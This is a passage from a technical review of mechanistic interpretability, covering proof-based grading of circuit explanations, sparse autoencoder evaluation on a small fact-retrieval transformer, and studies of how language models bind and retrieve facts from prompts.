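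The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$, or about 17 million, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs don't need separate checks. The proof must assume the worst possible effect for every part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
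|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| The head's separate paths, with little effect from the order of the numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also that attention grows with the size of the number | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is far below the real accuracy. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be closer to the real accuracy in models whose attention scores depended more purely on the size of the number. The gap between the two is therefore some indication of how much the explanation misses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade any explanation of a mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

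A grade like this can rank explanations that would all pass Méloux and colleagues' tests, but it may not produce a single best one, because one explanation may give a tighter guarantee and another a shorter proof. The grade also doesn't depend on a sample of prompts, so it avoids the problem Friedman and colleagues found, at least for the inputs the proof covers.

Relational retrieval has far too many possible prompts to run the model on all of them. The additive address suggests a shortcut. If the scores were exact sums and there were 100 entities and 10 relations, proving that the right comma always scores highest would take 108,000 comparisons, because each of the 1,000 possible queries would have to be compared with 99 wrong entities and nine wrong relations. A further check would have to show that the head copies each of the 100 values correctly.

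The scores are only approximately sums, which makes a guarantee difficult. Gross and colleagues found that, even in a one-layer model, assuming the worst case for each small error quickly left them able to guarantee almost nothing. In the fact-slot model, Layer 1 multiplies its queries by its keys, and errors from Layer 0 would enter both. The large margins leave some room for error, but whether it is enough is unknown.

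### What to expect from another seed

The number of runs limits what a researcher can claim about a design in general. The bound used earlier for the 8,000 test prompts also applies to runs. If a feature appears in all of $n$ independent runs, the share of runs without it could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 2% for the 151 models of Gross and colleagues, 39% for the six key-value models, and 95% for the fact-slot model, whose single run is by itself almost no evidence of how common its circuit is. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 runs, which is feasible for a model this small.

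Some predictions for those runs follow from the architecture, so they don't depend on counting. A two-layer model has to gather the facts in Layer 0 and select one in Layer 1. The address should also be close to a sum in most runs, though the attention weights could vary more between pairs than they did in this run.

The claim that most needs testing with more seeds is that one head carries only the address and the other only the payload. Muşat's networks are a reason for caution, because with spare layers only the first role was the same in all three. In the fact-slot model, each Layer 0 head could carry part of both the address and the payload, and Layer 1 could still separate the two if they lay in different directions.

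The patching experiment on the fact-slot model wouldn't work on such a run, because moving one head's output would move a mixture of the address and the payload. Wu and colleagues used a method that doesn't rely on heads. At the end of each program line, they found 26 directions in the residual stream that identified the variable's name and 10 that identified its number. Replacing only the activations along the name directions changed the answer as predicted in 87% of cases, and replacing only those along the number directions did so in 92%. The same test at the commas of a retrained fact-slot model would show whether it keeps the address and payload separate, regardless of which heads wrote them.

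## What does a known circuit show about interpretability tools?

Researchers usually can't check what an interpretability tool finds in a language model, because nobody fully knows what the model computes. With a small model whose circuit is already known, they can score the tool on whether it finds the variables the circuit uses.

Researchers often evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without a known answer to check against, by measuring how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how accurately someone can describe what a latent responds to. These scores can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal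 SAEs. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

### How an SAE works and how to score one

An SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The function $f$ sets most latents to zero, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. For some SAEs, the training loss also penalizes the total activation of the latents. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest ones across a whole batch, so $k$ is the average number kept per input.

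Nobody tells the SAE about entities or relations, so the researcher has to work out afterwards which latent, if any, stands for Anna. One way is to treat each latent as a detector of facts about Anna. Its precision $P$ is the share of the fact slots where it is active that are about Anna, and its recall $R$ is the share of Anna's fact slots where it is active. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

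Best-F1 is the highest F1 that any latent reaches for Anna. The SAE's score for the entity variable is the average best-F1 over all entities. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of average "coverage" and uses it to test whether SAEs find properties of the board in models trained on board games.

### The SAEs trained on the fact-slot model

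The team behind the fact-slot model trained BatchTopK SAEs on activations at the commas, each with 1,024 latents and $k = 8$. One used the output of L0H0, which holds the address. The other used the residual stream after Layer 0, which holds both the address and the payload. *Investigating Relational Composition* gives these scores:

| Variable | Activation | Mean best-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | L0H0 output | 0.585 |
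| Relation | L0H0 output | 0.778 |
| Value | residual stream after Layer 0 | 0.958 |
| Entity-relation pair | residual stream after Layer 0 | 0.195 |

A linear probe reads the entity-relation pair from the same residual stream with 100% accuracy. The SAE reconstructions explain about 99.9% of the variance at L0H0 and 99.7% in the residual stream. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the model keeps its full accuracy when these reconstructions replace the original activations. But Layer 1 receives only the sum of the active latents, so the model can stay accurate even if no single latent means anything.

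*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents the address as something the model uses but the SAE doesn't cleanly expose. The project write-up more cautiously calls the result a small example of the "dark matter" problem rather than a full case.

### Should there be a latent for each pair?

The additive address gives a reason to expect the SAE's low score for pairs, even though that score looks like its worst failure. A good dictionary for such a sum should have one latent for Anna and one for "lives_in", but none for the pair.

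We can calculate how such a dictionary would score. Assume again that there are 100 entities and 10 relations, all equally common. The Anna latent is active for every "Anna lives_in" fact, so its recall for that pair is 1. But only a tenth of Anna's facts use "lives_in", so its precision is 0.1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18.$$

The "lives_in" latent scores lower, at 0.02, because only one in a hundred of its facts is about Anna. The best latent for the pair therefore scores 0.18, even though the dictionary is perfect. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 1,000 pairs would get the reverse scores.

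| Dictionary | Entity | Relation | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per entity and one per relation | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| One latent per pair | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |

The measured score of 0.195 is almost exactly what the first dictionary would get, so it doesn't show that the SAE failed. Comparing it with the probe's 100% is also unfair, because the probe can combine evidence from the whole vector while best-F1 allows only one latent. A fairer test would predict "Anna lives_in" whenever the best Anna latent and the best "lives_in" latent are both active. The board-game study has a second score that also combines latents, measuring how well the state of the board can be recovered from all of them together. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which also trained SAEs on a board-game model, warns that the study's two scores are easy to confuse although they measure different tasks.

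The match with 0.18 doesn't show that the dictionary is good either. A latent active for only 41% of Anna's facts, spread evenly over the relations, would still score 0.16 on the pair. The scores for the separate variables are better evidence. At L0H0, the first dictionary would score 1 for both the entity and the relation, but the SAE scored 0.585 and 0.778. According to the write-up, the address was even less clean in the residual stream.

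An F1 of 0.585 could come from a latent that is active for all of Anna's facts but also for many facts about other people, with a precision of 41%. It could also come from a latent that is active only for Anna, but for just 41% of her facts. In the second case, the SAE may have split Anna into several latents, each covering a few relations. If two latents each covered five relations, each would have an F1 of 0.67. A researcher could then recover Anna by grouping the latents, which wouldn't work if each latent mixed several people. Reporting precision and recall separately would distinguish these cases.

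Intervening on the latents would be a stronger test. If one latent represents Anna and another represents Ben, switching the first off and the second on at a fact slot should make the model retrieve that fact when asked about Ben. The write-up describes interventions on the whole address, but none on individual latents.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and training

An SAE can also fail because of how the researcher set it up. The team used the same dictionary size, sparsity and type of SAE at both places, so their results can't show whether a different SAE would have done better.

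Each SAE's dictionary was large enough, with 1,024 latents when the address needs about 110 and the payload another 100. It may have been too large, since the spare latents make it easy to split the representation of Anna into several parts.

The sparsity setting is a more likely cause. A perfect dictionary would need two active latents at L0H0, one for the entity and one for the relation, and three in the residual stream. The SAEs had eight on average. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with too few active latents merges features that tend to occur together, and one with too many mixes features in other ways that reconstruct well.

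*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of size and sparsity by training TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. It measured how often a latent stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while changing the dictionary size made a difference of only about two points. Reconstruction improved as $k$ increased, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would have led to the less reliable latents. A latent for one entity out of 100 would count as rare by this definition. But these values of $k$ are much larger than eight, and staying active under paraphrase is different from detecting the right entity.

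Rarity alone can't explain the fact-slot scores. If there are 100 entities and 100 values, each value is as rare as each entity, yet the SAE found the values almost perfectly.

A sparsity setting can even determine whether the address appears as two parts or as a single pair. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines the argument that a penalty on total activation favours latents for common combinations over latents for the parts. Suppose the vectors for Anna and "lives_in" are perpendicular and have length one. Representing their sum takes a total activation of 2 with two separate latents, but only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, with one latent pointing along the sum. The penalty is therefore lower for the single latent, even though the model built the address from two parts.

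BatchTopK limits the number of active latents but doesn't penalize their strength, so training with $k = 8$ created no such pressure to merge them. With $k = 1$, the SAE would have to represent most addresses with a single latent, and its 1,024 latents are enough to give each of the 1,000 pairs its own. The pair score at L0H0 could then rise from about 0.18 towards 1 without any change in the model. Training SAEs with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8 would test this. *From States to Dynamics* did a similar sweep, training several types of SAE at many levels of sparsity and plotting coverage for each one.

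The type of SAE could matter too. Korznikov and colleagues generated each artificial activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%. The fact-slot SAEs had an easier problem, with fewer directions to find than dimensions, and BatchTopK did find the payload. Still, training a TopK SAE on the same activations would take little effort.

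Another possible cause is the encoder. An SAE chooses its latents in a single step, with the same matrix for every input. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, this causes systematic errors when a model packs more features into a vector than it has dimensions, and older methods that search for the best combination for each input can avoid them. A researcher could keep the fact-slot SAE's directions and use such a search to choose among them. If the entity score rose, the encoder would be the cause, and if it didn't, the directions would probably be wrong. A more powerful search also has risks. On artificial data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that one type of SAE with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the features.

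Too little training seems a less likely explanation. The team analysed the SAEs after a million steps, when almost no reconstruction error remained. More training could still have changed the latents, but the remaining error would have done little to drive that change.

### Latents that carry information in their strength

Best-F1 treats a latent as either on or off. This fits a variable such as "the fact is about Anna", but not the code in *Order by Scale*, where relative strength marks the order of two items. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports how SAEs represent that code.

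In one of these SAEs, a single latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in size, so the information was concentrated in very few of them. Scaling the strongly correlated latent up or down made the model swap the order of its output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active. Scaling an inactive latent leaves it at zero, so all the swaps should come from cases where it was active, which implies that it was active in about 64% of cases.

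Suppose a latent's activation is 2 when Anna comes before Ben and 1 when Ben comes before Anna, and the two orders are equally common. The latent is active in both cases, so as a detector of "Anna first" it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A latent that was always active and carried no information would get the same score. Counting the first latent as active only above 1.5 raises its F1 to 1.

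The coverage score partly deals with this problem by trying ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and keeping the best result. But one threshold can only divide a latent's values into high and low, so it would lose most of the detail in a continuous quantity such as the difference in attention. The threshold could also affect the fact-slot scores. If the Anna latent is strongly active for Anna and weakly active for a few other people, counting every positive value as active lowers its precision, even though a reader could easily tell the cases apart.

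The scaling experiment shows that the latent influences the order of the output, but not that it fully represents that order, since 22% of outputs did not swap even when the latent was active.

### Circuits known by construction

The fact-slot circuit can't serve as an independent test of probes, patching or attention scores, because researchers used those tools to find it. If patching had given them a wrong result, their description of the circuit would contain the same error. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a circuit first and then building a model that implements it.

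Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, with no training, so the circuit is known in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested a circuit-finding method on Tracr models for four tasks, including reversing and sorting a list. The method ranked the query, key and value parts of each attention head by how many different SAE codes they produced. It ranked every part that belonged to the circuit above every part that didn't.

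That test was easy, though. A compiled model performs only one task, and any part that wrote something substantial to the residual stream counted as belonging to the circuit. The method therefore only had to separate active parts from inactive ones. In GPT-2, the heads outside a circuit are also active, because they perform other tasks.

InterpBench is a set of small "semi-synthetic" models whose circuits were specified in advance. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten of these models, along with four tasks in pretrained language models, to examine faithfulness, the score that researchers use to compare circuits. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's outputs match the full model's when the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt (resampling), with averages, or with zeros.

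They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. For each pair, they tested on new prompts which circuit more often gave the same answer as the full model, or on one task the correct answer. They then checked whether that circuit also had the better faithfulness score. The circuits came from four automated discovery methods, including Conmy and colleagues' method, which had been used to search GPT-2 for the year circuit. With resampling, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of the pairs from the language models, depending on the method, and in 2.5% to 16% of those from InterpBench. The worse circuit's agreement was usually only a point or two lower. A discovery method can therefore find the better circuit and then reject it because of its faithfulness score.

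Zero ablation led to larger losses. In one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by exchanging parts of the built-in one. The alternative scored higher on faithfulness than the built-in circuit in 72% of comparisons, and in those cases it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the built-in circuit did. Zero ablation did worse than resampling overall, but the comparison favours resampling because the test on new prompts also used it.

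Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacements, which produce inputs that the remaining parts of the circuit wouldn't normally receive. To test this, they restored the model's own signals on some connections outside the circuits for 100 of the wrong choices. In 96 cases, the better circuit then had the higher faithfulness score, on new prompts as well. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors, but the researchers chose the cases and tried up to 50 restorations for each, so the test doesn't provide a ready-made correction.

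The results also show a problem with using agreement as the standard. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by the EAP-IG method agreed with the model slightly more often on average than the built-in circuit of the same size, and they tied on the tenth. On one task, for example, the built-in circuit agreed 97.8% of the time and the discovered ones 100%. Agreement therefore can't show whether a method has found the circuit that the makers specified. Researchers can test that only by comparing the connections themselves, which requires knowing the correct ones.

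### Known data, unknown mechanism

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) specified the process that generates the data and let training determine the circuit. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, which moved at random between four hidden states and produced one of six visible symbols at each step. Each symbol usually revealed the hidden state in the easy version but gave very little information about it in the hard version.

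The experiment tested whether the model's activations contained the four states and the rules for moving between them. The experimenter grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state, and counted how often one state followed another. The table shows how far the resulting probabilities were from the true ones, where zero is a perfect match.

| Version | Trained model | Trained model, through an SAE | Untrained model | Shuffled states |
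|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained model looks successful compared with the shuffled states, but an untrained model does almost as well. Its activations already reflect the recent symbols, which are enough to work out the states. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. Knowing the right answer therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned it. The SAE didn't help in any version, but it was small and trained for only two passes through the data, so this is weak evidence against SAEs in general.

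The fact-slot probes have the same gap because the write-up includes no untrained model for comparison. The contrast between L0H1 and L0H0 partly fills this gap for the payload, since two random heads would be unlikely to differ so completely. For the address, patching provides evidence that doesn't depend on probes.

### Certainty or resemblance

A circuit built into a model gives researchers a reliable way to check a tool's findings, but it may be unlike anything training would produce. For indirect object identification, a programmer would probably start by detecting the repeated name, whereas Adhikari's trained model added up the names and subtracted the repeated one. A tool that works on the programmer's circuit might therefore fail on the trained model's circuit.

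Geng and colleagues' results suggest that built-in circuits can make a tool look better than it is. With the four discovery methods combined and resampling as the replacement, choosing by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 8.7% of the InterpBench pairs and 18.0% of the pairs from language models. The tasks and models also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how the circuits arose.

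As a compromise, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. Training determines what each neuron does, but the design guarantees that the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. An SAE should be able to find these vectors, and they made this easier by matching the SAE to the MLP, with 8,192 latents and eight active.

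The SAE latent closest to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. So even with the right size and sparsity, an SAE can miss the directions of a trained model, and adjusting those two settings alone might not have solved the fact-slot team's problem. A transcoder wouldn't apply directly to their model, which has no MLPs.

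This design also leaves the attention heads as hard to interpret as those in any other transformer. Researchers can use it to test whether a tool finds the right features in an MLP, but attention heads perform most of the computation in relational retrieval.

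## Do language models retrieve facts from a prompt in the same way?

The fact-slot model finds a fact by its content. The query contains Anna and "lives_in", and the model reads the comma whose address contains both. Early studies of language models suggested that these models instead number the facts as they read them and later look up the answer by its number.

### Tags that work like numbers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds one vector, called a binding ID, to "Alice" and "France" and a different one to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, they proposed, the model retrieves the country with the same binding ID as Bob.

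Feng and Steinhardt took the average activation at the second country and subtracted the average at the first. If the model adds the tags, the countries should average out, leaving the second tag minus the first. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should then swap the two tags. This swap reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, and swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both, so that the tags matched again, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

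This averaging would have failed if the tags were random in each prompt, so the second pair must get much the same tag every time. In that sense, the tag works like a number. Token positions matter much less. When the experimenters altered the model's position signals so that the two names seemed to have switched places, the answers hardly changed. The model apparently numbers each pair as it reads it and then relies on that number.

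The tags also carry over between tasks to some extent. On a task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, tags computed from a different task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another method.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for the attention heads that do this kind of lookup. The prompts contained seven statements such as "The apple is in box F" and then asked what one of the boxes contained. The object comes before the box in the statements and after it in the question, for the same reason that the fact-slot task reverses its query. Llama-7B got 66% right, where guessing would give 14%. A circuit of 72 heads did equally well when the researchers replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages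 and left the MLPs unchanged.

They then tested what the heads transmit. Suppose a prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. A second prompt has different boxes and objects and asks about its third box. If a head transmits the number of the queried fact, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from "document" to "cross", the third object in the first prompt. About 70% of the heads in the two middle stages of the circuit carried this information. The heads in the last stage then used it to find and copy the object.

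*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a scheme similar to the fact slot. The model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, which records whether it is the first or second of its type. The model stores one copy of the ID next to the payload as its address and moves another copy, the pointer, to the token where the information will be used. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload. This last step is the same as in the fact-slot circuit, but the address is a number instead of a description of the fact.

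Looking up by number takes more layers than matching by content. The model has to find "Box F" by its content to get the number, carry the number to the end of the prompt and then use it. The fact-slot model has too few layers for this. Layer 0 could find a number at the word "Anna" in the query, but the model would need one more layer to copy it to the question mark and another to use it. This may be why the model matches by content.

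### Three ways to find the answer

Most of the evidence for numbering came from prompts with two or three facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that language models combine it with two other methods. They designed pairs of prompts in which each method would give a different answer. In one example, each prompt says what four people love and then asks about one of them:

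| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Fact 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Fact 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fact 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The experimenters run the model on the second prompt, save the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and patch it into the run on the first prompt. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

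In positional retrieval, the saved vector contains the queried fact's position. Ann is in the second fact of the second prompt, so the model reads the second fact of the first prompt and answers "jam". In lexical retrieval, the vector contains the queried name. The model finds Ann in the first prompt and answers "ale". In reflexive retrieval, the vector contains a pointer to the answer's own token. The pointer leads to "pie", which also occurs in the first prompt, so the model answers "pie".

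Some questions require reflexive retrieval or something like it, even though it seems roundabout. One example is "Who loves tea?". The model reads "Tim" before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't contain tea, and a search for tea won't match it. But the later token "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it searches for tea.

The model could also have answered "pie" because the saved vector already contained the answer, not just a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first prompt. The patched model didn't answer "cod", which is expected if the vector held only a pointer, since the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun, it did answer "cod".

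The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten tasks. With 20 facts, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last fact, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the answers that none of the three methods predicted came from facts near the one the signal pointed to, so the model seems to represent a fact's position only roughly.

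The other two methods compensated, and their relative importance depended on word order. Lexical retrieval mattered more when the answer came last in its clause, and reflexive retrieval mattered more when it came first. Attention-blocking experiments supported this. When the answer came first, blocking the query word's attention to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even with the query word's attention to all the entities blocked, because lexical retrieval needs only the query word itself.

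The 20% figure measures only how often the model follows the positional signal when the three signals point to different facts, which they never do in an ordinary prompt. When the experimenters made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the fact they both indicated.

To describe the mixture, they gave each fact $i$ a score

$$Y_i = w_P\, N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L(i_L)\,[i = i_L] + w_R(i_R)\,[i = i_R].$$

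$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the indices of the facts that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and a square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve $N$ centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on $i_P$, so neighbouring facts also get some of the score. With 20 facts, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The experimenters fitted it to the average answers from patched runs, covering all 8,000 combinations of the three indices.

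The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answers, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing all facts equally, because it puts all the probability on one fact and the model often chose another. Replacing the bell curve with a single number while keeping the other two signals gave about 0.85. These scores measure the fit to averages over many prompts, so they don't show how well the formula predicts the answer to any one prompt.

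Natural text rarely lists 20 facts in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the facts. The mixture hardly changed at first, even when the prompt was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the model relied slightly more on the positional signal, even though it became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first fact. They suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

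Lexical retrieval resembles the fact-slot circuit more than the other two methods do, but this doesn't show that the small model has learned one of a language model's three methods. Both word-order experiments suggest that the methods depend on the order of the tokens, and a fact-slot prompt always has a comma after the whole fact, where the model can gather all of the fact's information.

### Label tokens as slots

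*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit that more closely resembles fact slots. It traces how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B handle a different task, few-shot classification. The prompt gives labelled sentences, such as a complaint about a restaurant labelled "bar" and a pleasant evening labelled "foo", and the model has to label a new sentence. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can only get them from the prompt. The paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

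They found that each label token works as a slot. It already contains the label's identity (the payload), and about 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers add the class of the preceding sentence (the address). At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with these addresses and copy the labels from the matching slots.

Two patching experiments in Qwen3-4B separated the address from the payload. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the attention keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. When they instead swapped the two labels throughout the prompt,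 the attention values in the same layers accounted for 86% of the effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the slot's address depends on the class rather than the particular sentence.

Removing 20 of the readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, but removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. The model has so many readers partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven. But removing 17 of the 20 readers and amplifying the other three recovered only part of the loss, so the 17 must contribute something that the three lack.

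The circuit also has parts that the fact-slot model doesn't require. One is a gate that controls whether the readers retrieve anything. Softmax forces every head to attend somewhere, and when there is nothing to retrieve, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, called an attention sink. If a label occurs twice, early-layer heads detect the repetition, and the model adds a certain direction to the residual stream at the end of the prompt. This lowers the readers' attention scores for the sink, and their attention moves to the slots. Adding the direction artificially to a prompt without repeated labels had the same effect on the scores, while adding a random direction had little effect.

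The origin of the gate signal is only partly known. Removing 16 heads that detect repeated tokens in Qwen3-4B closed about half the gap in the signal between prompts with and without repeated labels. In the other two models, removing the corresponding heads changed the signal in the expected direction but didn't change the margin as predicted. Llama-3.2-3B also has a weaker gate. It still produced a label on 67% of prompts without a repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

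Another set of about two dozen heads lowers the score of the most recent label. Removing these "brakes" from Qwen3-4B raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small also lower the score of what they attend to, but in Qwen3-4B the researchers could test what such heads are for.

Gao and Gao tried to predict how much attention a reader gives to the matching slots. If $n$ of $N$ slots match, each match scores $L$ points above the other slots, and $c$ stands for the sink and all other tokens, then the share is

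$$w = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N - n) + c}.$$

With $n = 1$ and $c = 0$, this formula gives the fact-slot model's attention when all distractors score equally. Constants fitted to each head on prompts with 12 examples predicted its attention on prompts with one slot per class with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama. With 18 examples the errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of the heads. Each head's total attention to matching slots stayed roughly constant. For example, one head gave them a total of 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine.

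The same problem may affect the fact-slot model. The estimate that it would still attend to the right comma among 50 uses the same arithmetic, with a lead measured on prompts of five to eight facts. The arithmetic is correct, but the lead may change on longer prompts.

When the labels are real words, their meanings also influence the model's answer. With labels such as "animal" and "food", about 2.9 nats of Qwen3-4B's margin came from the examples in the prompt and 2.5 from the words' meanings. When the experimenters swapped the labels, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food", the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a margin of 0.35. In a model trained only on arbitrary symbols, the labels have no prior meanings that could interfere with the examples.

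The circuit consists of populations of attention heads, and how well it accounts for the model depends on the test. Qwen3-4B kept roughly half or more of its margin when only 79 heads were left active at the end of the prompt and the other heads' outputs were taken from similar prompts. When 67 of these heads were tested with the other heads' outputs replaced by averages from natural text, they did no better than randomly chosen heads. A later set of 189 heads produced a larger margin than the full model, partly because it left out some heads that reduce the margin.

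### A hand-built model and a trained one

Gao and Gao also built the circuit in two small models, setting the weights of the first by hand. That model has three attention-only layers. The first writes the addresses and detects repeated labels, the second pools the repetition signal, and the third retrieves the label. On prompts with repeated labels, the readers put only 2% of their attention on the sink, and the margin was 0.83 nats. Removing the repetition detector raised attention on the sink to 54% and cut the margin to 0.39 nats. Adding the gate signal back restored the margin to 0.84 nats. These parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that a model would learn them in training.

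The model trained for this test had four layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters. Each "sentence" consisted of three invented words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. In six runs, the model learned to retrieve labels from slots, using one or two reader heads in the last layer instead of 90. It never learned a gate for ignoring the slots. Such a gate would not have improved its answers, since it answered equally well whether or not a label had been repeated.

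They then changed the training data so that retrieval would fail on some prompts. When no label was repeated, the correct answer was a new, unpredictable label, so copying one from the prompt was always wrong. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were around 9 nats on prompts with repeated labels and around 2 on the others. In two runs, pushing the gate signal towards "not repeated" lowered the margin from 9 to about 1, while a random push of the same size left it at 6 or 7.

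This experiment shows that the training data can determine whether a gate forms, but it is weaker evidence about why pretrained models have one. In the changed task, repetition was the only sign that retrieval would work, so any model that learned the task had to respond to repetition in some way. Training on natural text may produce a gate for a similar reason, since most natural text contains no labelled examples, but nobody has tested this in a pretrained model.

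The fact-slot circuit's lack of a gate is easy to understand, because every prompt in that task contains the answer and skipping retrieval would never help the model. To study a gate there, researchers could add prompts that query an entity-relation pair they don't contain.

### Adding a role to a name

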